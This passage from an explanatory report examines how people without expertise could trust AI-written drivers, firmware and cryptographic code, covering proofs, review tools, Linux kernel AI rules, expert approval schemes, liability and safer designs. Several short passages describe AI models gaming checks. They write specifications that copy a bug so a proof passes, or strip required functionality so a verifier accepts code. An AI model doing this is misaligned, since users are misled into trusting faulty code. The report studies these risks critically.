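The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much a user could rely on a successful proof. With GPT-5.4-mini, about two in five programs that passed would be faulty. A failed proof is even less informative, because most correct programs failed too.

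Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that matched the task description. When a faulty program passed, the specification was sometimes too weak to exclude the fault. More often, in 111 of 185 cases, it described what the faulty program did instead of what the task required. In the earlier example of a network driver that should accept at most 1,500 bytes, such a specification would repeat the code's mistaken limit of 1,501, and the proof would succeed.

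Wang and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and stopped each verification attempt after 30 seconds, so a current coding agent would probably complete more proofs. Their automatic method for sorting the specifications agreed only moderately with human judgement, which makes the share of faithful specifications uncertain but doesn't affect the pass rates in the table.

For faulty programs, the share of faithful specifications rose from 25% to 29% when the models could revise them after seeing the verification results. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then got worse. A proof can fail because either the program or the specification is wrong, and a model that assumes the specification is wrong may change a good one to fit a bug. Hiding the code would prevent the model from copying bugs into the specification, but it also makes the proof harder. For correct programs,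 only 9% passed when the model had not seen the code, compared with 18% when it had.

Other work confirms that a proof can succeed without exposing a wrong specification. *AuXSpec* (2026), a review of 300 test problems, found 14 mistakes in specifications through human review and proofs. Nine of these were found only by human review, after somebody had already proved a theorem about each wrong statement.

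Wrong specifications often produce no error message. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) covers 1,215 AI-written specifications for data analysis, of which 52% were correct. Of the 578 incorrect ones, 58 failed to produce a working program. The other 520 produced programs that ran but did the wrong analysis.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write specifications for 164 small tasks. A specification passed only if there was a proof that it accepted each known correct result and no proof that it accepted a wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 1%. But even when experts had written and reviewed the specifications, the best model could prove that they accepted all the correct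 results for only 30% of tasks. Many of the failures therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the proofs, so a specification that failed wasn't necessarily wrong.

### Examples and plain language

Non-experts who cannot read a formula can still judge a result they understand. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, has an AI model write several versions of a program and looks for inputs on which they disagree. For a program that finds the numbers two lists share, the user might have to say whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, the tool discards the versions that repeat a number. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

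Showing users example outputs works well when they can recognise the right answer. If the diary program showed its owner that "hello" encrypts to "hello", they would see the problem. But if it showed "ifmmp", which only shifts each letter by one, the output would look encrypted and they couldn't tell that it was insecure. Differences between versions are also less informative for encryption, because two secure programs normally use different nonces and so produce different outputs for the same message.

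*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates Python code into plain English. It uses mostly fixed rules, because an AI-written summary might leave out an important detail. An AI model then marks lines that may not match the request and generates questions about them for the user. Across the tests, the share of working programs ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% without this help and from 65.4% to 93.5% with it.

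Two programmers judged that 156 of 191 bugs in code from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 in code from Claude Opus 4.7 were visible in the English text. Nearly half of these arose because the request left open a question that the user is best placed to answer, such as whether to report an error or quietly use a default value.

The bugs that stayed hidden mostly involved details of Python and its libraries, such as a function with an unexpected side effect. Drivers probably have many bugs like this. A non-expert can understand the sentence "The driver requests a block of memory from the kernel" without realizing that the request may put the driver to sleep when it must not sleep.

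*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that users must check the specification themselves, since only they know what they want, and that it should therefore read like ordinary language. The robot experiment suggests that ordinary language is not enough. Yuan and colleagues may have had better results because their tool shows users a particular line and asks a specific question about it, whereas people in the robot experiment had to consider every plan the rules allowed. But a tool can ask only about problems that it or its AI model has detected, so it may never ask about a missing secrecy requirement.

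### Shared standards and undocumented devices

Users don't have to check a specification themselves if experts have already done so. Ciphers and internet protocols have public standards, and one formal version of a standard can serve everyone who uses it, as can a correction if somebody finds a mistake. Symbolic Software could identify the rounding mistake in Cryspen's ML-KEM specification because there was a public standard to compare the specification with.

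AI can help turn such standards into formal specifications. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents did this for 20 network message formats, including those of DNS, the system that finds a website's address. Another tool then produced C or Rust code for reading the messages, with a proof that the code is correct and handles memory safely. A non-expert can benefit from this code without understanding the specification. But the proof doesn't cover what the program does with the messages after reading them.

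A driver for an undocumented device has no such standard to follow. The user or the coding agent has to work out by experiment what each register does, and the specification records their conclusions, whether or not they are correct. For example, the OmniOS fan driver used invented voltage labels. It would have met a specification that required readings to stay near those labels, but the readings would still have been meaningless.

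An existing driver for another operating system gives the author something to compare with, as Linux's driver did for Varankin's Wi-Fi project. The comparison can catch copying errors, but not mistakes in the original driver.

Experts could still write part of the specification once for many drivers, because a kernel's rules about sleeping, locks and memory are the same for every device. Other network drivers for LionsOS could probably reuse much of what Zhao and colleagues wrote about the connection to the operating system, but a different device would need its own description. If the device is undocumented, its user and anyone they can persuade to help may be the only people who ever read that description.

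## Could an expert hold the code back until it is approved?

Expert escrow, as the term is used here, means that nobody may use a piece of code until a qualified person has approved it. The term does not appear in any of the sources discussed. The nearest established term is software escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a supplier's source code and releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. That protects customers from losing support for a product, but not from faults in it.

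Unlike a non-expert user, an expert could decide what the code has to do and check whether it does it. But experts are scarce and also miss faults, and most users can run the code without asking one. No study discussed here tested holding back AI-written drivers, firmware or ciphers until an expert approved them, so the value of doing this is inferred from related practices.

### What a scheme has to settle

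If a coding agent gives a network driver to a user who can't read the code, the user can run it before an expert approves it. A strict scheme would therefore require either that the agent deliver the code to someone else or that the computer refuse any driver the expert hasn't signed.

The expert needs more than the source code. A compiler can introduce timing leaks, so an expert reviewing a cipher should also examine the compiled program. For a driver, the expert needs to know the exact device and kernel version. Somebody also has to try the driver on the device, and the user may be the only person who owns one. So the scheme has to allow trials before approval, preferably on a computer that holds nothing valuable.

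The arrangement also needs a clear condition for releasing the code. A good condition would list what the expert must confirm, such as a lock on every shared counter and a trial with the kernel's memory checker that produces no warnings. Finding nothing wrong in two days is a weak condition. The user should pay for the review whatever its result, because an expert who is paid only for approving code has a reason to approve it. The user and the expert also have to agree in advance who bears the loss if approved code fails.

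Approval covers one version of the code. A computer can recognise that version by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters the code. But the kernel around the driver also changes. The internal functions that drivers call can change between Linux versions, so a driver outside the official source may need changes after an update. Even if the driver still runs unchanged, the expert's reasoning about locks or memory may no longer hold.

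### What Linux asks of people who submit AI-written code

Linux maintainers already do something similar. No change enters the official kernel until a maintainer accepts it, and the maintainer can read the code, question its author and ask for more tests.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. They should also explain which tools they used, what they asked for and how they tested the result. Maintainers may treat tool-generated code like any other, ask for extra tests, give it lower priority than code written by people, or reject it. If contributors can't defend their code, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review.

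The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A person has to review the AI's work, add that line and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that looks for bugs must try to demonstrate any bug that isn't trivial, test its fix, and state what it couldn't test.

These rules deliberately exclude non-expert users. ZioMario admitted that he couldn't answer for the C code behind his graphics card, and that admission would have disqualified the code.

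The developer Dave Hansen proposed the first document, and *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content* (Hansen, 2026) records the argument over his draft. Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviews memory management code, objected to treating AI models as just another tool. He argued that they let people with no expertise send in complete changes, while maintainers still have to do all the reviewing. He added that his part of the kernel accepts changes unless a reviewer objects. If so, a flood of submissions could let bad code through because nobody had time to object, and an escrow scheme would need to avoid this weakness. Hansen thought the existing rules were holding for now. But according to the Linux kernel documentation's change log (2026), the version that took effect on 20 January included a section very close to one Stoakes had written, to reassure people that maintainers could act forcefully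 against a flood of poor submissions.

The kernel project's attempt to label AI-written code was less successful. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes made to Linux 7.3 by its seventh test version carried the "Assisted-by" label, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the label and others left it off deliberately, so an escrow scheme couldn't rely on people to declare which code needs an expert either. The current text of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the label. Torvalds also rejected rules against using AI for particular kinds of work, because he thinks what matters is whether developers understand what they are doing.

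### The rule for new drivers

Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains drivers/staging, a collection of Linux drivers that don't yet meet the kernel's usual standards. He keeps plenty of simple cleanup work there so that newcomers can learn how to contribute.

On 15 July 2026 Arsenii Pashchenko posted 61 changes to one of these drivers, which controls a Realtek Wi-Fi chip. After Kroah-Hartman objected, Pashchenko apologised for the messy submission and said that an AI model had suggested ideas, drafted some of the descriptions and helped with some cryptographic code. He said he had made and checked the routine clean-ups by hand. In his reply to the series, Kroah-Hartman (2026) pointed out that the rules required AI use to be disclosed in the changes themselves. He called the first change "obviously-wrong" and told Pashchenko to learn kernel development without AI first. He also wrote that the person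 whose name is on the code, not the tool, is responsible for it.

Ten days later, in *usbio: fix two out-of-bounds accesses and a hang* (2026), Kroah-Hartman answered a contributor whose AI model had found three faults in a USB driver and written all the fixes. The contributor had compiled the code, reviewed the results and accepted responsibility, but Kroah-Hartman was unhappy that the model had done all the work. He said that on average only two-thirds of AI-written changes were right.

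In early August he announced that he would reject AI-written changes to drivers/staging. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) quotes him as saying that using AI to clean up this code defeats the purpose of having it. So the rule protects a place to learn, and It's FOSS points out that AI-written changes remain acceptable elsewhere in the kernel.

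His only exception is for security fixes that contributors have tested on the actual hardware, and they must describe how they tested them. According to Linux Pro Magazine, he finds AI models good at spotting suspected security faults, but estimates that a third or more of their results are "flat out wrong or harmful". His estimate is close to the 35% false-alarm rate that Lin and colleagues measured for their reviewer of kernel code, although the two figures cover different things. A hardware test shows that a fix works on that device, but it may not reveal a new fault that the fix introduced.

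Kroah-Hartman also wrote that it is very obvious when newcomers submit AI-written code. But he can't know how often he has failed to notice it. When somebody asked what would stop people from trying until they caught him off guard, Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), replied only that the announcement was a warning not to try.

### FreeBSD and QEMU

FreeBSD expects an expert to check the code before anyone submits it. The guidance that ZioMario's critic quoted in the passthrough thread would let a non-expert submit an AI-written driver that a capable person had checked, but the non-expert has to find that person.

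FreeBSD's wider position on AI-written code is less settled. *FreeBSD policy* (Plura, 2025) reported that the project's core team had clearly rejected such code because of concerns about licences. But in its own statement, quoted in *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, the team said it was still looking into a policy. In January 2026, Mingrone added a separate AI policy for participants in Google's Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects (*GSoC*, 2026).

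The hardware simulator QEMU had in effect banned AI-written contributions by August 2025, according to Corbet. It did so for legal reasons, as OpenBSD did when it refused the ext4 driver.

### What a signature or certificate covers

By default, current versions of Windows load a new kernel driver only if it has Microsoft's digital signature. To get one, developers can run Microsoft's Hardware Lab Kit, a large set of automatic tests, and submit the results with the compiled driver. Or they can use attestation signing, in which a registered company vouches for its driver and Microsoft signs it without those tests. In either case, nobody at Microsoft normally reads the source code.

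The signature links a driver to a company that Microsoft can hold to account, but it doesn't show that the code is correct. In June 2021 Microsoft confirmed that it had signed a malicious network driver aimed at gamers. An approved driver can also fail later. CrowdStrike's driver had passed Microsoft's tests, but the update that crashed Windows in July 2024 was a data file for the driver, and such files didn't go through the tests.

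The US and Canadian governments run a validation programme for cryptographic code under a standard called FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic module, such as a chip or a library, and the two governments review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Testers compare the module's outputs with known correct ones and check how it creates, stores and erases keys. The rules also restrict how a module may generate nonces for AES-GCM, so the process covers some faults that ordinary test vectors miss.

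But the certificate covers only the module. An app could contain a validated library and still send its messages unencrypted. Validated modules can also have serious faults. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues showed that a library in Infineon's chips produced weak keys. Some of the affected devices had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous standard, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards had the same fault.

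Validation often takes more than a year and applies to a particular version. If the developer corrects a fault, the new version needs its own approval, and until it is approved users may have to choose between the certified version and the corrected one. An escrow scheme would face the same problem whenever a driver needed an urgent fix.

### Outside assessment in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security assessments for most digital products before they go on sale. Under the EU's 2024 timetable, the rules for appointing outside assessors have applied since 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

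Even then, most manufacturers will assess their own products. The European Commission expected self-assessment to always be enough for about 90% of products. Operating systems and network interfaces belong to a stricter class, whose makers need an outside assessor unless they follow a recognised European standard. Makers of firewalls and hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines) normally need one even if they follow such a standard. Open-source products in these classes don't need an outside assessor if their technical documentation is public.

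Mandatory outside approval is close to escrow, because the product can't go on sale without it. But assessors may rely on design documents and tests instead of reading every line of code. A major change to the product can require a new assessment.

The act would cover a company that sells a device with an AI-written driver. It doesn't cover someone who makes a driver for their own laptop, because they aren't supplying a product to anyone. Most hobbyists who give their drivers away without any commercial activity also fall outside it.

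### Are there enough reviewers?

In November 2026 Stoakes announced that he could no longer review changes outside the areas he maintains, because AI had produced too many of them. In the message quoted in TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, he says only that he will do less reviewing, although the article makes this sound like a resignation. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that AI-written work was about half of what he saw, if not more.

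Torvalds was more optimistic. In the same month, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reported that he had suggested the worst might be over. Even if he is right, reviewers were already scarce before AI-prompted patches surged. More than half of the memory management changes that Lin and colleagues sampled from 2024 received no review.

Reviewing all 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 within the roughly eight weeks it takes to reach a seventh test version would occupy about 58 experts full time if each change took an hour. Many changes need far less than an hour, but a new driver may need days. In April 2026 Kroah-Hartman received a single submission that added 52,564 lines and had no description. Kroah-Hartman (2026), replying to *staging: octeon*, asked the sender not to use AI. SmartBear, which sells code review software, advises reviewers to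 read no more than 500 lines an hour. At that speed, reading the submission once would take about 105 hours, although reviewers could go faster through any code that had only moved from elsewhere in the kernel.

AI models can do some of the early work. Posch reports that a kernel developer has funding to run several leading models on each change, partly to weed out invented findings. But Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, warns that the kernel's AI reviewer still sometimes reports bugs based on hardware details that don't exist, and a maintainer then has to spend time disproving them. Tabba thinks such a finding is worse than a missed bug. This may be true for a busy maintainer, but an escrow user would probably rather pay for an hour of wasted work than install a faulty driver.

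### How much do experts miss?

Experts have missed serious faults in the kinds of code that escrow would cover. In 2014 the security firm iSEC Partners reviewed the Windows driver and start-up code of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program. The firm reported 11 problems, none of high severity. The next year James Forshaw, a researcher at Google, found two more vulnerabilities in the driver, one of which could let an ordinary program take full control of the computer.

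A timing leak in another Infineon cryptographic library lasted much longer. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab reported that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years. The danger to most owners was small, because an attacker would need special equipment and physical access to the device. But specialist laboratories had missed the leak in about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels, even though the code's purpose was to protect keys.

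These cases show that experts can miss serious faults, but not how often. In a 2013 experiment, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found 2.33 on average, or a third. None found all seven, and about a fifth found none. They were freelancers reviewing web code, so a kernel specialist might do much better on a driver.

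More reviewers would find more faults. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of finding a given fault, at least one of two reviewers would find it 56% of the time, and at least one of five would find it 87% of the time. But reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult faults, so the gain would probably be smaller, and each extra reviewer costs more money.

### What a review might cost

VeraCrypt, the successor to TrueCrypt, includes a driver, start-up code and cryptography, so its 2016 audit gives an idea of the work involved. The French security firm Quarkslab spent 32 person-days on the audit, mainly checking earlier problems and reviewing new features. It reported eight critical vulnerabilities, three medium ones and 15 minor ones or other concerns.

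The median US salary for an information security analyst was $124,910 in May 2024, or about $480 for each of 260 working days. At that rate, 32 days of work would cost about $15,400. A security firm would charge more, because this figure leaves out overheads and profit.

The code will also change after the first review. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their small kernel 26 times while verifying it. If a driver had as many updates and each took an expert one day, the updates would add about $12,500 and bring the total to nearly $28,000.

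Hardly anybody would pay about $28,000 for an expert review to get one laptop's Wi-Fi working when a supported adapter costs far less. Reviewing a simple driver might take only a day or two, but even $1,000 is more than most of these devices are worth. If 1,000 owners of the same device shared the full cost, they would each pay about $28. A manufacturer or a charity might also pay, as donors did when they gave about $70,000 towards the TrueCrypt audit.

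### Who is liable if approved code fails?

In the Linux project, taking full responsibility for code means answering questions about it and fixing its faults, but not usually paying for damage. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows, so if an accepted driver wipes a user's disk, the user will probably get only an apology and a fix. An escrow expert could agree by contract to pay for damage, but would have to charge for the risk or buy insurance against it.

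The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect caused their loss. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally.

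The directive would help some users of low-level code more than others. A user could claim the cost of restoring family photos that a manufacturer's driver destroyed, but if an encryption program exposed their diary, the loss of privacy alone wouldn't entitle them to compensation under the directive, although other laws might. Manufacturers can also remain liable for faulty updates, or for failing to supply an update the product needs to stay safe.

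The directive offers much less to people who ask an AI model for a driver and install it themselves. It excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its introduction also says that source code on its own is information, not a product. The company that provides the AI model counts as its manufacturer, but it's unclear whether a court would call the model defective because it wrote one faulty driver. Experts who only review code aren't on the directive's list of liable businesses, so a claim against them would normally depend on their contract or on national negligence law.

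### The best case for escrow, and a way around it

Escrow would make most sense for a driver that many people need. Its supporters could agree on a device and kernel version, and have a specialist list the requirements before the agent writes any code. The agent would write the driver and run the memory checker, and an AI reviewer would look for faults. The specialist would spend their limited time on the parts that require knowledge of the kernel or the device. Owners would try the driver on spare machines, and everyone else would receive only the approved version. Levin's AI-written change to Linux also had the advantage of an expert in charge.

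If the expert listed the requirements first, they would also add safeguards that the users didn't know to ask for. The expert might often tell users to choose an established program, which could be their most valuable advice.

The main objection is that code for one's own computer doesn't have to pass any of these checks. A maintainer can keep a driver out of Linux but can't stop its author from running it. Windows has a test mode in which owners can load drivers that Microsoft hasn't signed, and developers need something like it to test their own work. An AI company could hold back low-level code until an expert approved it, but the user could ask a different company's model or download an open-weight one.

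An employer can require approval of code that runs on its own computers, and a manufacturer can do the same for the devices it sells. For private users, escrow would be voluntary, and people like ZioMario are already running their code.

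## Which designs limit the damage when the code is wrong?

Someone who runs a driver that no expert has read can still choose where it runs, what it can access and which language it is written in. These choices limit the harm from many faults, even if nobody finds the faults. The measurements of how well these choices work come from code that people wrote, so applying the results to AI-written drivers, firmware or cryptographic code is an inference.

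### Running a driver outside the kernel

If a driver in user mode crashes or writes to the wrong address, it normally harms only itself, and the system can restart it. Geller, of the news site Cybersecurity Dive, reports that the 2024 CrowdStrike failure stopped more than 8 million machines. One commentator in the article thought the severity would probably have been very different if the software had run in user mode.

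Microsoft is trying to move other companies' drivers out of the Windows kernel. According to Microsoft's *Raising the bar together* (2026), some will run in user mode, and Microsoft's own class drivers will replace others. A class driver serves a whole type of device, such as USB sticks. If a device follows the standard for its type, its owner may not need a new driver.

Linux still runs most of its drivers in the kernel. *Rust for Linux* (Li, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) explains that isolating drivers never caught on in mainstream kernels because isolation was slow and arguably added little security. An attacker who controls an isolated driver can still attack the kernel through the data the driver exchanges with it. This security objection matters less to someone who mainly fears that a faulty driver will crash their laptop.

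Isolation also doesn't protect whatever the driver handles. Many operating systems can run a file system as an ordinary program, and de Grivel's ext4 driver could probably have worked that way. A crash would then have stopped the file system without stopping the kernel, but a mistake could still have written the wrong data to the disk.

In March 2026 Anush Elangovan, a vice president at the chip company AMD, published an experimental driver for AMD's Radeon graphics cards that runs entirely outside the kernel. Claude Code wrote it in Python, and Elangovan said he "didn't open the editor once". According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python*, the driver can reserve memory on the card, set up queues of work, send commands and wait for them to finish. It bypasses several layers of AMD's software, which makes it useful for finding bugs in those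 layers.

But the Python driver works through AMD's existing kernel driver, which still handles most tasks, including sharing the card between programs and managing its memory. A possible later version, mentioned in the code, would control the card directly and lose those features. A mistake in the current Python code will usually end only the Python program, though a bad command might still make the card hang. The owner of an unsupported device can't copy this approach as easily, because they have no kernel driver to do the rest.

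### Limiting which memory a device can reach

Even a driver outside the kernel could do damage through its device, for example by giving a graphics card the wrong address and making it overwrite part of the kernel. Many modern computers can prevent this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit between the devices and the memory. The kernel gives the IOMMU a table of the addresses that each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks any read or write that the table doesn't permit.

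The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* describes a framework that combines both protections. It lets an ordinary program control a device directly and uses the IOMMU to confine that device. Virtual machines can use it for passthrough. People who want passthrough, as ZioMario did, are probably safer if the AI-written code relies on an established framework to confine the device.

An IOMMU limits which memory a device can access, but it doesn't restrict the driver's own code. A driver in the kernel can still write to the wrong address, and a device can still corrupt data in the memory it is allowed to use.

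The user also has to trust that the IOMMU is working. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 2025) warned that the firmware on some ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI motherboards indicated that the protection was active when it had failed to set up the IOMMU. An owner who checked the firmware's settings would have found nothing wrong. The computer was exposed only until the operating system loaded its own defences, and an attacker needed physical access to plug in a malicious device.

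### Memory-safe languages

Rust's compiler rejects many programs that would misuse memory. Each value has one owner, and Rust releases the value's memory when the owner no longer needs it. Code that uses the value after that doesn't compile. Other checks happen while the program runs. If a driver tries to read item 12 in a list of 10, Rust stops it with a "panic" before it reads the memory beyond the list. In a kernel, a panic can bring down the whole machine, but it doesn't leak or corrupt the neighbouring data.

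Li and colleagues examined 240 vulnerabilities in Linux drivers and judged whether Rust would have prevented them. It would have eliminated 82 (34%) automatically. Preventing another 113 (47%) would also have required the programmer to follow certain practices, such as checking explicitly for integer overflow so that the driver doesn't panic. The other 45 (19%) would have remained, because Rust can't check whether a driver follows all of the kernel's rules or makes correct assumptions about its data. A non-expert can rely on Rust to prevent only the first group, since nobody has measured how often AI models follow the practices needed to prevent the second.

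Special processors can provide some of the same protection for C. One design, CHERI, stores the limits of the permitted memory with every address and checks them at each access. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that CHERI would block 70% of nearly the same set of driver vulnerabilities and Rust 84%, though the Rust figure apparently includes vulnerabilities that Rust blocks only with careful programming. Existing C code needs few changes to run on CHERI. But the 70% depends on the kernel cancelling old addresses after it releases the memory, which the FreeBSD-based kernel for CHERI can't yet do. Without that, CHERI would block 38%. Ordinary PCs also don't have these processors.

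*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports Google's measurements of Rust's effect. Memory faults accounted for less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. People have had less time to find faults in the newer Rust code, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of several thousand times. These figures are a better guide to choosing a language than IOActive's favourable result for C.

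The one vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image library, never reached a public release. Android's memory allocator, the code that hands out blocks of memory, had also made it harmless. The allocator places inaccessible areas around large blocks, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently changing other data.

About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer may do things the compiler can't check. Drivers need such code to control hardware and to call the parts of Linux written in C. Linux therefore has a layer of Rust code that wraps these operations in safe functions. A non-expert can search a driver for the word "unsafe", but even a driver without it depends on that layer for its safety.

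Linux's Rust layer has faults of its own. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), an AI agent examined it for an hour and 45 minutes, reported 15 problems, and reproduced all of them. In 11 of them, a driver could break Rust's memory rules using only supposedly safe functions. A driver has to use the functions in a particular way to trigger these problems, and the paper doesn't show that an ordinary program could exploit any of them. *Asterinas* (2025) notes that the layer also doesn't stop a driver from sleeping where kernel code must not sleep.

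Greg Kroah-Hartman announced the first public vulnerability record for Rust code in the Linux kernel in December 2025. The fault could only cause a crash. The kernel project issued 159 records for C code on the same day. Linux contains far more C than Rust, so these counts don't show which language is safer.

### Linux's automatic checker

eBPF is a system for loading small programs into the Linux kernel. Before the kernel runs one, a part of the kernel called the verifier checks it automatically. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program's structure, for example for instructions that the program can never reach. It then simulates every instruction along each possible path and records what each value could be at that point. To save time, it skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case.

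Suppose a program needs bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet, counting from 0.

| The program's action | What the verifier has established |
|---|---|
| Gets the addresses where the packet starts and ends | The length is unknown, so no read is safe yet |
| Adds 14 to the start address | The length is still unknown |
| Stops if the result is beyond the end | If the program continues, the packet has at least 14 bytes |
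| Reads bytes 12 and 13 | Both are among the first 14 bytes, so the read is safe |

If the programmer leaves out the third action, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet in the user's tests was long enough. A program that passes should access only memory it may use, call only permitted kernel functions with valid arguments, and always finish. The user doesn't have to write a specification or understand the code to get these guarantees.

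Verifiers reject some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that puts two records into an 800-byte block of memory. If the first record takes 300 bytes, the second starts at 300 and may use the remaining 500. The total can never exceed 800. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting point and permitted length separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

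The verifier's error messages can be hard to act on. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that a message shows where the verifier stopped, although the real problem arose at an earlier instruction. A coding agent can keep revising a program until the verifier accepts it. Acceptance means much more than passing a fixed set of tests, because the verifier considers all inputs. However, the agent might get the program accepted by removing something it was meant to do.

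An accepted program can also be wrong. *Heimdall* (2026) describes an AI-assisted tool that found 137 places in 115 eBPF programs where the program called a kernel function without checking whether it had worked. If the function was supposed to fill a block of memory and failed, the program might use whatever was there before. The verifier permits this as long as the program may access the block.

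The verifier is a complex piece of kernel code. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,766 eBPF faults from 2016 to 2025 that it classes as vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 were in the verifier, 222 in the compiler that turns an accepted program into machine instructions, and 1,851 in the kernel code that supports eBPF programs while they run. Most come from the kernel's record of corrections, and only 197 from public vulnerability databases, so many may never have been a practical danger. Some were serious, though. One made the verifier treat a value as 0 when it was 1, which could let an attacker read and change kernel memory.

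Attempts to make the verifier less strict can add new faults. Two research projects let a program supply a proof of its safety when the verifier can't find one, and a small checker in the kernel checks that proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker, some of which allowed it to accept false proofs. They wrote and formally verified a replacement. In their tests, it accepted every valid proof that the old checker had accepted, rejected the forged ones and ran faster. Its guarantee still depends on the verifier correctly specifying what must be proved.

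eBPF can replace some simple drivers. The Linux kernel documentation's *HID-BPF* says that half of Linux's drivers for input devices, such as keyboards and joysticks, only correct one key or one byte in a device's description of itself. An eBPF program can do this instead, and can also block a command such as a faulty firmware update. If an AI model writes the correction badly, a key may type the wrong letter, but the program is much less likely to crash the kernel. It can't take over the work of a full graphics or Wi-Fi driver.

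### Firmware that can return to an earlier version

A bad firmware update can leave a device unable to start, and then its owner may have no easy way to install a fix. Some devices guard against this by storing two copies of their firmware. An update overwrites only the copy that isn't in use. A small start-up program then tries the new copy and returns to the old one if the new one fails, say, three times in a row.

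Automatic rollback to an earlier version works only if the device can recognise a failure. Firmware for a washing machine might start normally and then overheat the water. If the device only checks that the firmware has started, it will keep the faulty version. That check also won't detect a security fault, which may have no visible effect.

The protection works only if the start-up program stays intact, so users lose it if they let an AI model replace that program too. Restoring an old copy of the firmware may not undo changes made outside it. Restoring a copy would not by itself have helped owners of the Ubuntu laptops, because their flash chips were blocking any further writing.

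Manufacturers sometimes deliberately block a return to older firmware, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known vulnerability. Before trying AI-written firmware, a user should therefore test whether the device can return to an earlier version, using firmware that already works. No study discussed here measured how many devices this ability has saved.

### Cryptographic libraries that are hard to misuse

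A study by Lazar and colleagues, cited by Elsayed and colleagues, found that most cryptographic failures in real software came from programs that misused cryptography. A well-designed library can prevent some of this misuse by leaving fewer decisions to the programmer. With Google's Tink, a program supplies a key and a message, and the library generates the nonce and adds the check for tampering. A model using this interface couldn't repeat a nonce the way one of the Rust programs did. *Intent-Based Cryptographic API Design for Cryptographic Agility* (2026) describes another library, eUCRITE, which picks the algorithm after the programmer chooses low, medium or high security.

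*When Security Meets Usability* (2026) recommends going further, with a single function that sets up a whole secure connection. It also advises against reporting errors as codes that the program can ignore. Following this advice would prevent the cryptographic equivalent of the unchecked results in eBPF programs. *Privacy-Preserving Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of Python libraries, which found that programmers need clear instructions and help with tasks such as storing keys, as well as a simple interface.

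There is little evidence on whether AI models choose such libraries without being told to, and none of the studies discussed here counted which libraries they pick. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024) found that ChatGPT sometimes chose the wrong security interface for a task, but that model is now old. Privacy International's agent first invented its own encryption and then chose a retired library, which is discouraging but only one case.

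Developers may be able to make models write more secure code by adjusting their internal representations. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) compared how five models represent secure and insecure versions of the same program, then shifted the models' representations towards the secure versions as they wrote new code. This raised the share of secure results by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which users of commercial models don't have.

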